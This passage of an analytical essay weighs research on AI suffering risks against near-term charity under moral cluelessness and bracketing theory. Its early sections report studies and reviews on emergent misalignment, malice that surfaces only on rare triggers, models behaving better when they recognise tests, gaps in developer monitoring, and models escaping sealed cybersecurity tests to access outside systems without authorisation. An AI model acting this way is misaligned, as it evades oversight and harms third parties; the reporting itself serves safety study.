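In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across test questions. From the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training, they could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. An average over eight questions may therefore depend a good deal on which eight the researchers choose. The team also varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less general misalignment, but found no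 strong examples.

Adoption is harder to observe from outside, because a company can change how it trains its models without announcing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that researchers at Anthropic, a leading developer, tested inoculation prompting and found it effective against reward hacking and the misalignment that follows from it. The bargaining work was at an earlier stage, and at the end of 2025 the charity was still drafting policies to propose to companies.

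Researchers get no feedback on how their work affects suffering itself. Even after powerful AI systems exist, people will see only one history and won't be able to compare it with one in which nobody did the research.

### From a test score to less suffering

The rate of malicious answers is a good proxy for long-run suffering only if three things are true. Models that do better on the test must also behave better in use. Techniques that improve today's models must also improve the much more powerful ones that could cause suffering on a vast scale. And behaviour that developers judge to be better in those models must lead to less suffering.

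If each step depends only on the one before it, and the relationships are linear, the correlations multiply. With invented correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the test score's correlation with reduced suffering is 0.09. In the simulation without feedback, a correlation of about this size gave best guesses a small advantage over coin flips. But if the last correlation is −0.3, the product is −0.09, and better test scores are associated with more suffering. The test results, replications and thank-you letters from developers would look the same in both cases.

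The Center on Long-Term Risk has a reason to think the last correlation is positive. It considers malicious personas an especially worrying alignment failure for suffering risks, because an AI that wants to hurt others could be far worse than one that ignores them. The case for a technique that specifically reduces malice is therefore stronger than the case for alignment work in general. But the technique sometimes confines malice to unusual contexts instead of removing it, which weakens the case. A model that behaves well until a rare trigger appears could pass the eight-question test and still be dangerous.

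The charity has also investigated whether training models on games in which one player's gain is another's loss makes them spiteful in other settings. This is closer to the conflicts it fears, but it had not published the results when it reported on its work in 2025.

### Detecting misalignment in today's models

Even the claim that a current model is well behaved can be hard to establish. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts. *Anthropic's August 2026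 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", and that it had not noticed an eleven-month gap in a classifier at the time.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders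 could have known.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. The review is therefore better evidence about the strength of the company's case than about the models. In March, METR (2026) had raised a related concern about an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the test less sensitive.

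Searches can also miss things for more ordinary reasons, such as leaving out some of the records. In 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off. It found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found transcripts that the scan had left out, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

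As with the chlorine dispensers, the error came partly from which records people examined, and an outside request helped expose it. Anthropic could correct the error because it had kept the transcripts and could search them again, but there is no such record of the effects of a paper on AI conflict.

### Acting with little feedback

The Center on Long-Term Risk responds partly by waiting. Under the name "strategic readiness", it studies when and how an intervention would reliably reduce suffering risks. Its *2025 Plans* mention "nearcasting", or forecasting on the assumption that powerful AI will arrive soon and resemble today's systems. Staff also plan for different scenarios and model what an intervention would do in them, looking for the conditions in which it would help.

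The charity also plans to watch for signals that it is time to act. One hypothetical signal is that companies have begun to let AI systems negotiate important contracts with little supervision. A useful signal has to come late enough to be informative and early enough to leave time to act, and nobody has past cases to test the choice of signal against.

The charity has also published a memo on what makes an intervention robust, and it says it has developed tools for judging whether its own work on personas and bargaining would reduce suffering risks or increase them. According to DiGiovanni, an effective intervention must cause a change that would not have happened anyway, and the change must last. He adds that much research in the field is aimed at finding interventions that would still work if researchers' current understanding turned out to be wrong, as some of it surely will. But a lasting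 change will be harder to undo if it turns out to be harmful.

Researchers can limit the damage by choosing targeted interventions, such as changing how AI systems bargain, which alter a few things they understand relatively well. Broad interventions, such as reducing political polarisation or promoting norms against risking terrible suffering, could help in many possible futures, including unforeseen ones. But they influence many things at once, which gives them more ways to backfire. DiGiovanni leaves open which approach is better. A targeted project depends on a particular theory of how the harm would come about, and may achieve much less than expected if that theory leaves out something important. Broad work sometimes has a practical advantage because researchers can measure polarisation within a few years, though this wouldn't show whether the work had reduced the risk of suffering.

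The charity has also put building capacity ahead of direct intervention. It planned to devote most of its 2025 research to language-model experiments that outsiders could easily understand and judge. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, these would develop relevant expertise and lead to collaboration with AI companies and other safety researchers. Its goal for the year was to become known as a leader in one useful area. Follow-up papers are direct evidence of progress towards this. But a good reputation will give more influence to whatever the charity later recommends, including any mistakes.

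MichaelStJules quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, as saying that whenever he investigated an AI-related intervention, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. So he ended up doing almost entirely "meta" work, such as helping to train people and build knowledge.

In the forum discussion, steve2152 thought that this sort of doubt could go too far. Suppose two equally skilled teams get an hour with the rulebook of a new board game. The team that studies it will probably beat the team that watches television, even though neither has had any feedback. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks planning without feedback is worthless. But the players can learn from the rulebook how the pieces move and what counts as winning. Someone planning for AI decades ahead may know what outcome they want but be wrong about how their actions will affect it, and then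 a careful plan can do worse than no plan.

More practically, steve2152 suggested judging projects one at a time and dropping a promising one only if the story about harm is about as clear and specific as the story about benefit. A firefighter does not leave a house to burn because wetting the walls might have unforeseen consequences. This rule would stop vague worries from blocking every project, but it does not protect against specific harms that nobody has thought of, which are the main thing feedback would otherwise reveal.

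### Work that outsiders can't check

Much of the strategic-readiness research is private, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says this research has mainly supported the charity's own two lines of work. Some secrecy makes sense if publicity can alert people who want to do harm, but it also means that an economist or AI engineer who could spot a bad assumption may never see the research. There is also turnover among the few people who do see it. The charity's executive director stepped down in January 2025, and one of the two people who took over left that August. The charity wanted to hire a strategic-readiness researcher partly to keep the work going.

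A suffering-risk group that keeps some of its work private could ask sceptical outsiders to read it and publish their overall verdict. METR's reviewers read material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and it changed their opinion of the company's monitoring. The group's reviewers would need to be free to publish an unfavourable verdict. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, although it made no redactions and METR says its conclusions did not change. Outside reviewers could find flaws in the group's reasoning, but they could not observe the eventual results any better than the researchers could.

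### More evidence and less time

Rapid progress in AI helps researchers by giving them real systems to test. Tan and colleagues ran most of their experiments by paying to train a commercial model, and others can repeat them without waiting decades for results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that powerful AI is 20 years away and each experiment takes a year. Researchers then get 20 rounds of trial and error. If powerful AI is only 4 years away but each experiment takes a month, they get 48. But all of these rounds are about how models behave in tests. In neither case can researchers see the effect on long-run suffering and then try again.

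The time available seems to have shrunk. DiGiovanni cited a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2059. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Fast progress has also made this ability harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the models now do so well on the company's best task-based tests of it that the tests are no longer informative.

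One advantage of a short wait is that today's models are more likely to resemble the ones that matter, so evidence from experiments like those on inoculation would carry over better. This helps less with the slower work of deciding which interventions are robust, because no experiment settles that question. One direction the Center on Long-Term Risk considered for 2025 was developing AI assistants to help with strategic questions of this kind. Such assistants might quickly find considerations that a handful of people had missed, but their advice about the long-term future would be as hard to check against results as the advice of the people they were helping.

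## Do measured results show that near-term relief does good overall?

Feedback covers only the effects that someone measures, which are a small part of what follows from a grant. GiveWell cut its estimate for the chlorine dispensers after learning that fewer people were drinking treated water than it had believed, but it learned nothing about what the people who did drink it would do with their extra years of life. The philosopher Hilary Greaves noted in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the standard calculation for malaria nets counted only the deaths of children under five.

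Suppose a net saves a three-year-old girl. She may live another sixty years and have children. But parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer, so the population might grow by less than one person, or even shrink. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) cites many studies in which lower fertility fully offsets the fall in child deaths and others in which it only partly does. If the population does grow, more people will eat meat, and farms may take over more land from wild animals. A larger population may also produce more inventions, and healthier children may grow up to be more productive. Both could speed up economic growth and bring forward new technologies, including dangerous ones. Greaves also mentions the worry that governments may do less for their citizens' health when foreign donors pay for it.

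Reforming a farm also has side effects. If eggs from uncaged hens cost more, some shoppers will buy something else, perhaps beans or chicken meat. Their choices change how many animals farmers raise and how much land they need for feed, and therefore how many mice, insects and worms live on that land. Inspectors who check barns for cages don't measure these effects.

### Effects that cancel out and effects that don't

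In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that unforeseeable effects leave people clueless about which actions have the best consequences. Mogensen illustrates the problem with a story told by a priest, Max Tremmel, whose predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral said he had once rescued Adolf Hitler, then a boy, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, anyone watching from the bank would have judged the rescue a complete success. Lenman used the problem to argue against consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine what is right, but Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

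One answer is that effects fade with time, as G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 and J. J. C. Smart agreed seventy years later. Greaves thinks this is wrong even for trivial acts. Someone who helps an old woman across the road slightly delays other people, some of whom would have conceived a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born, and everything that person does is an effect of the help. The number of people whose existence depends on the help grows with each generation.

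The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out almost exactly. Suppose an act has *n* independent side effects, each as large as the intended benefit and equally likely to be good or bad. The average size of their net effect is about 0.8 × √*n* times the intended benefit. With 10,000 side effects, that is about 80 times the intended benefit, so the act is nearly as likely to make the world worse as to make it better.

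Greaves argues that this need not trouble someone who decides by expected value. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If a net side effect of +80 is exactly as likely as one of −80, the two average to zero, and the intended benefit of 1 makes helping the better choice. She calls cases like this simple cluelessness.

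Lenman had objected that this reasoning relies on a faulty principle, that possibilities should get equal probability whenever the evidence favours none of them. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the principle seems to give the cover a 1/2 probability of being red, because it is either red or not. But if you list ten possible colours, the principle gives 1/10. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails. She thinks that some restricted version must be true, since people need similar reasoning even to interpret a medical trial, and that it clearly applies to the story of the old woman. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she allows.

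In complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action would tend to be much better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is malaria nets, which may affect population size. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few rest on different evidence about food, innovation and the environment, so there is no reason to expect them to balance exactly. Giving each side a probability of 50% would therefore be a guess, without the symmetry that justifies equal probabilities in the case of the old woman.

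Greaves is more tentative about how to respond. She considers whether people should simply settle on whatever probabilities seem best to them and act accordingly. She also explores the alternative that they should have imprecise credences, which means keeping the whole set of probability assignments that the evidence supports equally well.

### Malaria nets and wishes for sick children

Mogensen draws an uncomfortable conclusion from imprecise credences. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children in the United States. An average wish cost about $7,500. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the nets saved the life of a child under five for roughly $4,480, so the money for one wish would save about 1.7 children if spent on nets.

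Mogensen then applies the maximality rule, which is to prefer one option only if its expected value is higher under every probability assignment in the set. Even a tiny effect on the chance of human extinction could outweigh 1.7 lives. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering this chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies that at least 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. As an invented example, suppose that spending $7,500 on nets changes the chance of extinction by one part in 10¹⁵ through its effects on population and technology. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that change is worth 10 lives. The nets' total value is then 1.7 + 10 = 11.7 lives if they lower the chance of extinction, or 1.7 − 10 = −8.3 lives if they raise it. A donor whose set includes both possibilities, and who thinks granting a wish has little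 effect on that chance, cannot rank the two charities.

This is different from thinking them equally good. If they were equal, saving one more child would make the nets the better choice. Here it would only change the totals to 12.7 and −7.3, and the donor would still have no preference. Someone who gives priority to suffering may dispute the assumption behind these figures that future lives are good, but changing the value of those lives does not make tiny probabilities easier to estimate.

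Mogensen argues that three ideas are hard to hold together: that long-run effects matter most, that the evidence about them is too poor for precise probabilities, and that donating to provide bed nets is clearly better than donating to Make-A-Wish. He isn't recommending Make-A-Wish. He concedes that he cannot prove credences must be so imprecise and relies on intuition for this step. The maximality rule can also permit you to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same event in quick succession. The first pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the second pays $15 if it doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but if your credence in the event is imprecise enough, the rule allows you to refuse each of them.

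Jim Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, thinks Mogensen's paper understates the problem because it omits considerations nobody has thought of yet and the possibility that aliens would occupy whatever space humans left empty. He also objects that Mogensen is still inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities but doesn't explain why.

### Worms, mites and springtails

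Near-term relief can have immediate side effects as well as remote ones, such as changes in extinction risk. Vasco Grilo (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, argues that most charitable work mainly affects tiny soil animals, including nematodes (microscopic worms) and springtails (small, wingless relatives of insects). Changing how people use land changes how many of these animals exist.

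Grilo starts from an estimate of 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes in the world's topsoil. He sets each one's welfare range (the difference between the best and worst it can feel) at 6.68 millionths of a human's. Multiplying the two gives about 2.9 × 10¹⁵ human equivalents, several hundred thousand times the number of people alive. Mites and springtails are less numerous, but he gives them larger welfare ranges.

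Grilo combines figures like these with estimates of how each intervention changes farmland, and reports the results in years of fully healthy human life per dollar. He estimates +138 for cage-free egg campaigns and +420 for buying beef. Veganuary, which encourages people to eat vegan food in January, gets −203 for 2024, and School Plates, a programme to make school meals more plant-based, gets −4,970 for 2023. These programmes meant to help animals appear to do great harm because eating less meat frees cropland, and wild land supports more soil animals, whose lives he thinks are more likely to be bad than good. Buying beef appears to help for the same reason. He considers the effects on the intended beneficiaries negligible compared with the effects on soil animals.

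These signs depend on a probability not far from one half. Grilo puts the chance that these animals' lives are bad overall at between about 55% and 59%, depending on the group, and says he is uncertain whether each intervention is beneficial or harmful. As a simplification, suppose that a good life has a value of +*m* and a bad life has a value of −*m*. If the chance of a bad life is *p*, the average value is (1 − 2*p*)*m*, which is −0.174*m* at *p* = 0.587. If *p* fell by nine percentage points, the average value would be slightly positive, and the verdicts on vegan food and beef would reverse.

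The size of the numbers is just as open to question. Nobody knows whether a nematode feels anything, and the EA Forum's topic page on *Soil invertebrates*, which Grilo edits, acknowledges large uncertainty about how intense their experiences would be. A donor might also refuse to base the decision on a vast population multiplied by a guess about tiny minds. Grilo has become less confident. He has since written that the effects on soil animals could be anywhere from negligible to the only effects that matter, and that he is very unsure whether more farmland means more nematodes or fewer. He now recommends research to reduce the uncertainty.

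The estimates are therefore too fragile to use in choosing a charity, and they don't establish whether cage-free campaigns help or harm overall. But a donor who dismisses them is relying on a view about nematodes or about how to treat such numbers, and inspecting more barns would provide no evidence for or against that view.

### DiGiovanni's unawareness argument

Nets and soil animals involve effects that people have at least thought of. Anthony DiGiovanni adds the problem of unawareness, not having thought of some of the possibilities that bear on a decision, and includes possibilities that people have thought of only in vague outline. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

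1. **The normative premise.** To justify preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, it is not enough that it seems good by some rule of thumb. You must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. **The conceptual premise.** If you understand the consequences too vaguely, you have no basis for expecting your idealised self to rate the action higher, lower or the same. Inventing a precise number would be arbitrary, and so would insisting on a best guess.
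3. **The empirical premise.** For any two actions, people's understanding of the total consequences really is that vague.

If all three are true, nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other. This applies to funding malaria nets, researching suffering risks and saving the money until later, though people could still choose between them from other motives, such as compassion.

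Most of the evidence DiGiovanni offers concerns the empirical premise. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that the considerations people know about are a biased sample. People tend to notice what interests them, what their friends discuss and what makes their plans look good. Someone who knows their sample is biased, but not by how much or in which direction, can't assume that the remaining considerations resemble it. Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't help enough, because even a category like "humans keep control of AI" contains both wonderful and terrible futures.

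DiGiovanni uses the example of AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. This research might reduce the chance that AI permanently takes power from humans, or it might make companies complacent and increase that chance. He puts the effect between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 1. He says that he invented these numbers, and that anyone who wants a narrower range has to justify it. Greaves and William MacAskill have taken the opposite view of a similar case. They doubt that any reasonable range of estimates would go as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on reducing AI risk. The dispute is over which ranges are reasonable, so neither side can settle it with an observed result.

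### Does success on local problems carry over?

People act successfully every day without knowing all the consequences. DiGiovanni explains this by arguing that people can trust a judgement when they understand the mechanisms that produce the result and when similar judgements have usually worked. The nurse adjusting a painkiller meets both conditions. She knows roughly what the drug does, and many earlier patients have had the same dose. She may not know of a rare interaction, but she has good reason to think it is unlikely to matter.

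DiGiovanni thinks neither condition holds for consequences across all places and times. Nobody understands how a civilisation with superhuman AI would develop or has a record of successfully improving one. People who try to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. Someone might support vegan campaigns for the sake of farm animals, turn against them after reading about soil animals, and then change their mind again because of how the campaigns might influence future attitudes to digital minds. DiGiovanni takes this history as evidence that more reversals are to come.

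The best forecasters are a possible counterexample, since they predict wars and elections better than chance without modelling every cause. DiGiovanni replies that those questions involve variations on familiar mechanisms, but total consequences may depend on mechanisms nobody has imagined. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly objects that people are unaware of relevant possibilities even in simple decisions, yet are not clueless about them. DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. He considers people clueless once the comparison changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

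If he is right, GiveWell's measurements can support a judgement about deaths from malaria without supporting one about the world as a whole. They are good evidence about malaria deaths because they meet his two conditions on that question. The same record is some evidence that GiveWell's staff reason carefully, which might help them with harder questions, but we can't tell from it how much.

### Replies to the argument

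In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* invited essays that challenged the argument or proposed a way to live with it. A commenter, Arepo, replied that people should act on the short-term value they can measure and count genuine unknowns as zero. DiGiovanni answered that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to think they cancel out exactly. For example, learning of a new harm should change what you expect of the harms you haven't yet discovered, and it would be a coincidence if the good and bad updates were equal. Arepo responded that people should revise their estimates when they learn something, but can keep using zero until then.

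Arepo's rule works well in Greaves's simple cases. It does not cover the effect of nets on population or of diets on wild animals. People already have some evidence about those effects, though they disagree about what it implies, and calling the effects unknown would mean discarding that evidence.

The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar case in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026). He argues that considerations nobody can know cannot count against the visible reason to save a child. He concedes that this is less straightforward when people can see several considerations but don't know how to weigh them, and gives the example of forest clearance that reduces insect numbers. He thinks such cases require a difficult judgement call but don't make reasonable judgement impossible. He is also more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad, impartially considered,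 than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

A critic in the comments asked Chappell to imagine an "Anti-Richard" who knows the same facts but judges that a nuclear war would be good in the very long run, and asked why anyone should trust one over the other. Chappell replied that a sceptic can ask this about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble the past, and that people eventually have to look at the claims and judge. The critic answered that judgements about jumping off cliffs are different because the people who got those wrong died. Nothing comparable has weeded out bad judgements about the next million years. Chappell is right that a lack of feedback doesn't make every judgement worthless, but the critic explains why confidence in his judgement about the long-run effects of nuclear war is hard to justify.

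Chappell also challenges the normative premise, using an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. You like two holidays so differently that you can't rank them, and adding $20 to either wouldn't change that. Someone hides the tickets in two bags at random and adds $20 to the right-hand bag. It seems obvious that you should take that bag, though you know you would have no preference once you saw which ticket was in it. So one option can be the better choice even if you would not prefer it once you knew more. DiGiovanni replies that such principles do not show which action has the better expected consequences. The example is also closer to simple cluelessness, since each ticket is equally likely to be in either bag. Nets and wishes have different mixtures of possible unknown consequences, so they differ by more than a saved life.

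Another essay, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, rejects the normative premise more directly, arguing that an impartial reason to help someone doesn't have to depend on an estimate of welfare across the world. This view fits how most people think about helping a child with malaria, but accepting it means giving up the claim that helping the child makes the world better overall.

Even if effects do not literally fade, good deeds may still have good consequences more often than bad ones. Chappell proposes this as a default, with many exceptions. He thinks saving people and giving them more control over their lives is more likely to help than to harm in the long run. This is plausible for human welfare, since health and education often lead to further benefits, but less so once animals count, because richer populations have generally eaten more meat. Chappell's critic argues that humans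 now do enormous harm to farm animals, yet Chappell doesn't seem to favour human extinction, so presumably he too treats the default as only one consideration among many. Even if long-run effects did fade, the effects on farm and soil animals would still matter, because they begin as soon as people change what they eat.

### Counting the unmeasured effects or leaving them out

The argument for moving money to relief began with the worry that research on suffering risks could do harm that nobody would observe in time. If unmeasured effects count, a malaria programme could also do such harm, by changing population, diets or the pace of technology. Either kind of work could therefore do more harm than good, though not necessarily with equal probability. A donor who accepts best guesses could think that relief is 60% likely to do good overall and research only 51%. But those percentages would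 come from the donor's views about population and AI, because no trial measures either probability.

Some relief is less exposed to this problem. Treating a dying patient's pain has little effect on population or farmland, and the nurse measures the suffering itself. A saved life is a less direct proxy for someone trying to reduce suffering, because the added years may contain a good deal of it. If Greaves is right that effects with no known direction cancel out on average, pain relief's small effect on population and land is a reason to prefer it to programmes with large effects on either. DiGiovanni would not accept this as a reason to think pain relief is better overall, because there may be systematic effects that nobody has considered.

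The donor could instead decide by measured effects alone. This would strongly favour relief, since almost all the hoped-for benefit of suffering-risk research lies in effects that nobody can measure. But the donor must then leave out the possible backfire of the research as well as the side effects of the nets, because counting unmeasured harm against only one of them would decide the comparison in advance. The donor also needs a reason for leaving these effects out. Nobody can measure them, which explains why they are missing from GiveWell's spreadsheets, but not why they should be missing from a decision about what does the most good. One possible reason is bracketing, the view that people should decide by the effects they aren't clueless about and set the others aside. Bracketing is a claim about how to make decisions, so the track record of relief can't help the donor defend it.

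## Can effects that nobody can judge be left out of the decision?

A donor who wants to choose relief for its measured effects needs a reason to leave the other effects out. Bracketing is the most developed attempt to give one. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues turn it into a formal theory in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025) and conclude that it favours near-term work. Their conclusion is notable because three of the four authors were at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the fourth did part of the work there.

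### Sets of probabilities

The theory starts from imprecise credences, the sets of probability assignments that Mogensen used to compare funding bed nets with granting wishes. Kollin and colleagues think they are especially appropriate when people know there are possibilities they haven't thought of, because nobody has a principled way to decide how much probability to reserve for those possibilities.

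They also adopt a version of Mogensen's maximality rule, under which one option is better than another only if no assignment gives it a lower expected value and at least one gives it a higher one. They compare this to the way vague words work. A man is definitely tall if he counts as tall wherever a reasonable person might draw the line. When the assignments disagree about which of two options is better, the chooser may take either.

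### Nets, wishes and the future

Kollin and colleagues apply the rule to the choice between providing malaria nets and granting wishes to sick children. Their simplified version has three beneficiaries: a child who might get malaria, a child who might get a wish, and future generations.

| | Malaria child | Wish child | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
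| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor pays for wishes, the chance that resources run out is 30%, and the expected total is 1 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6. If the donor pays for nets, the population may change, and the chance could be anything from 30% to 80%, so the expected total could be anything from 15 down to −60. Nets do better than wishes if the chance is below 36% and worse if it is above, so neither option is better. But if the donor brackets out future generations, nets are better, with a total of 10 compared with 1 for wishes.

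The example needs a small repair. On these figures, nets give future generations an expected score between −70 and 5, while wishes give them exactly 5. Nets are therefore never better for the future and usually worse. By the paper's own definition, this makes wishes clearly better for future generations, so the donor can't set the future aside. The example works if the chance with nets could also be as low as 20%, because nets might then be better for the future as well as worse. The paper says the specific numbers are largely unimportant, but the error matters because bracketing only removes effects that could go either way. Someone who thinks suffering-risk research can only be useless or harmful isn't clueless about it, and has to count the harm.

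### Pain relief and suffering-risk research

A similar table can compare pain relief with research on AI suffering risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant for pain relief would spare a dying patient 2 units of suffering, and that an AI catastrophe would cause 10,000. The donor thinks the research could lower the chance of catastrophe by as much as 1.1 percentage points or raise it by as much as 0.9. Pain relief might also change that chance, by up to 0.01 points in either direction. The table shows the expected units of suffering prevented.

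| | Patient | Beings threatened by AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 2 | −1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Research | 0 | −90 to 110 | −90 to 110 |

Neither the totals nor the column for beings threatened by AI shows which option is better. Relief is better for the patient under every assignment, so a donor who brackets chooses relief. They would choose it even if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, because the size of an effect doesn't matter once the effect has been set aside. The possible backfire drops out of the calculation along with the hoped-for benefit, so the donor isn't choosing relief to avoid doing harm.

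Bracketing also doesn't sort effects by date. Suppose research on malicious personas would make chatbots less abusive next year and would certainly spare their users 3 units of suffering. The donor isn't clueless about those users, so they stay in the calculation and the research comes out ahead, 3 units to 2. The donor would then be funding suffering-risk research only for the sake of chatbot users.

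### Two ways to leave people out

Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of the theory. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers beneficiaries one at a time, sets aside everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the results for the rest. In top-down bracketing, the donor looks for groups whose combined comparison is clear but would become unclear however the group was enlarged. An option wins if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. If one option is better for some groups and worse for others, neither wins.

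The two versions give the same result for the relief and research table, but different results for the following case. A charity has two plans, and who benefits depends on whether a law passes. The donor has no idea whether it will, so their credence that it passes spans the full range from 0 to 1.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, law passes | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Plan A, law fails | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
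| Plan B, law passes | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Plan B, law fails | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ada is better off under plan A. Plan A is better for Ben only if the chance of the law passing is above two-thirds, and for Cleo only if it is below one-third. Bottom-up bracketing therefore ignores the effects on Ben and Cleo and selects plan A because it is better for Ada, although plan B does 9 units more good whatever happens. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that you should choose an option whose total is higher in every possible state of the world. Top-down bracketing selects plan B, because the comparison for all three people together is clear. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because it always follows the comparison of total welfare when that comparison is clear.

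Top-down bracketing also has an odd implication. Suppose we add a fourth person, Dan, who gets the same as Ada. The theory favours plan A when we consider only Ada and Ben, and again when we consider only Cleo and Dan, but it favours plan B by 20 to 12 when we consider all four. The authors think this is justified because Ben's and Cleo's interests make a strong case for plan B only when considered together.

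### Going round in circles

Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Here are three more plans, with the law as uncertain as before.

| | Ada | Ben, if the law passes | Ben, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Plan Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Plan Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We can't tell whether X or Y is better for Ben, so we compare them only by their effects on Ada, and X wins. We also can't tell whether Y or Z is better for Ben, so we again consider only Ada, and Y wins. But Z is better for Ben than X whether or not the law passes, and he gains more than Ada would lose, so Z beats X.

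A trader might exploit this. Suppose you hold X and are offered a slightly worse version of X, then Y, then Z, and accepting any offer ends the trading. You can foresee that you would accept Z at the last stage, because Z beats X. At the second stage you would therefore be choosing between Y and Z, and would take Y. So at the first stage you are choosing between Y and the slightly worse version of X. X beats Y, and a very slightly worse X beats it too, so you accept. You now have less than you started with, though you could have kept X by refusing every offer.

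The paper's reply is that bracketing can be a theory of what to choose, which leaves open whether the chosen option is better. If all three plans are available at once, a sensible rule can permit any of them. For a series of offers, the paper first eliminates every plan that would at some stage mean taking an option with a clearly lower total than another you could realistically reach. This rules out both accepting the worse X and keeping X to the end, because Z has a higher total under every assignment. That leaves Y and Z, and bracketing selects Y. You avoid the trap, but only by choosing Y over the worse X, which reverses the ranking of that pair. The paper accepts this because it gives clear verdicts about total welfare priority over bracketing.

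This answers the objection about the trader. The circle is still just as strange, but it requires at least three options, so a funder comparing only relief and research will never face one.

### From bracketing to near-term work

The argument for near-term work then needs only one more premise, that people are generally clueless about what is best for beneficiaries in the far future but not about what is best for some of those alive soon. Kollin and colleagues expect a longtermist to reply that some events, such as extinction or the creation of a benevolent superintelligence, would fix the course of history so firmly that people can judge them. They answer that people can know which outcome is good without knowing which actions lead to it. In examples they borrow from the philosopher Simon Friederich, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and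 research meant to prevent pandemics might help somebody build a bioweapon.

The argument needs every reasonable range of estimates to include a negative average effect, but the examples show only that an intervention can backfire. If the research in the table ranged from 5 to 110, it would beat relief under every assignment, so there would be nothing to bracket and the theory would favor the research. Bracketing therefore can't replace the argument over whether suffering-risk research has a positive expected value, because it only covers cases where nobody can tell.

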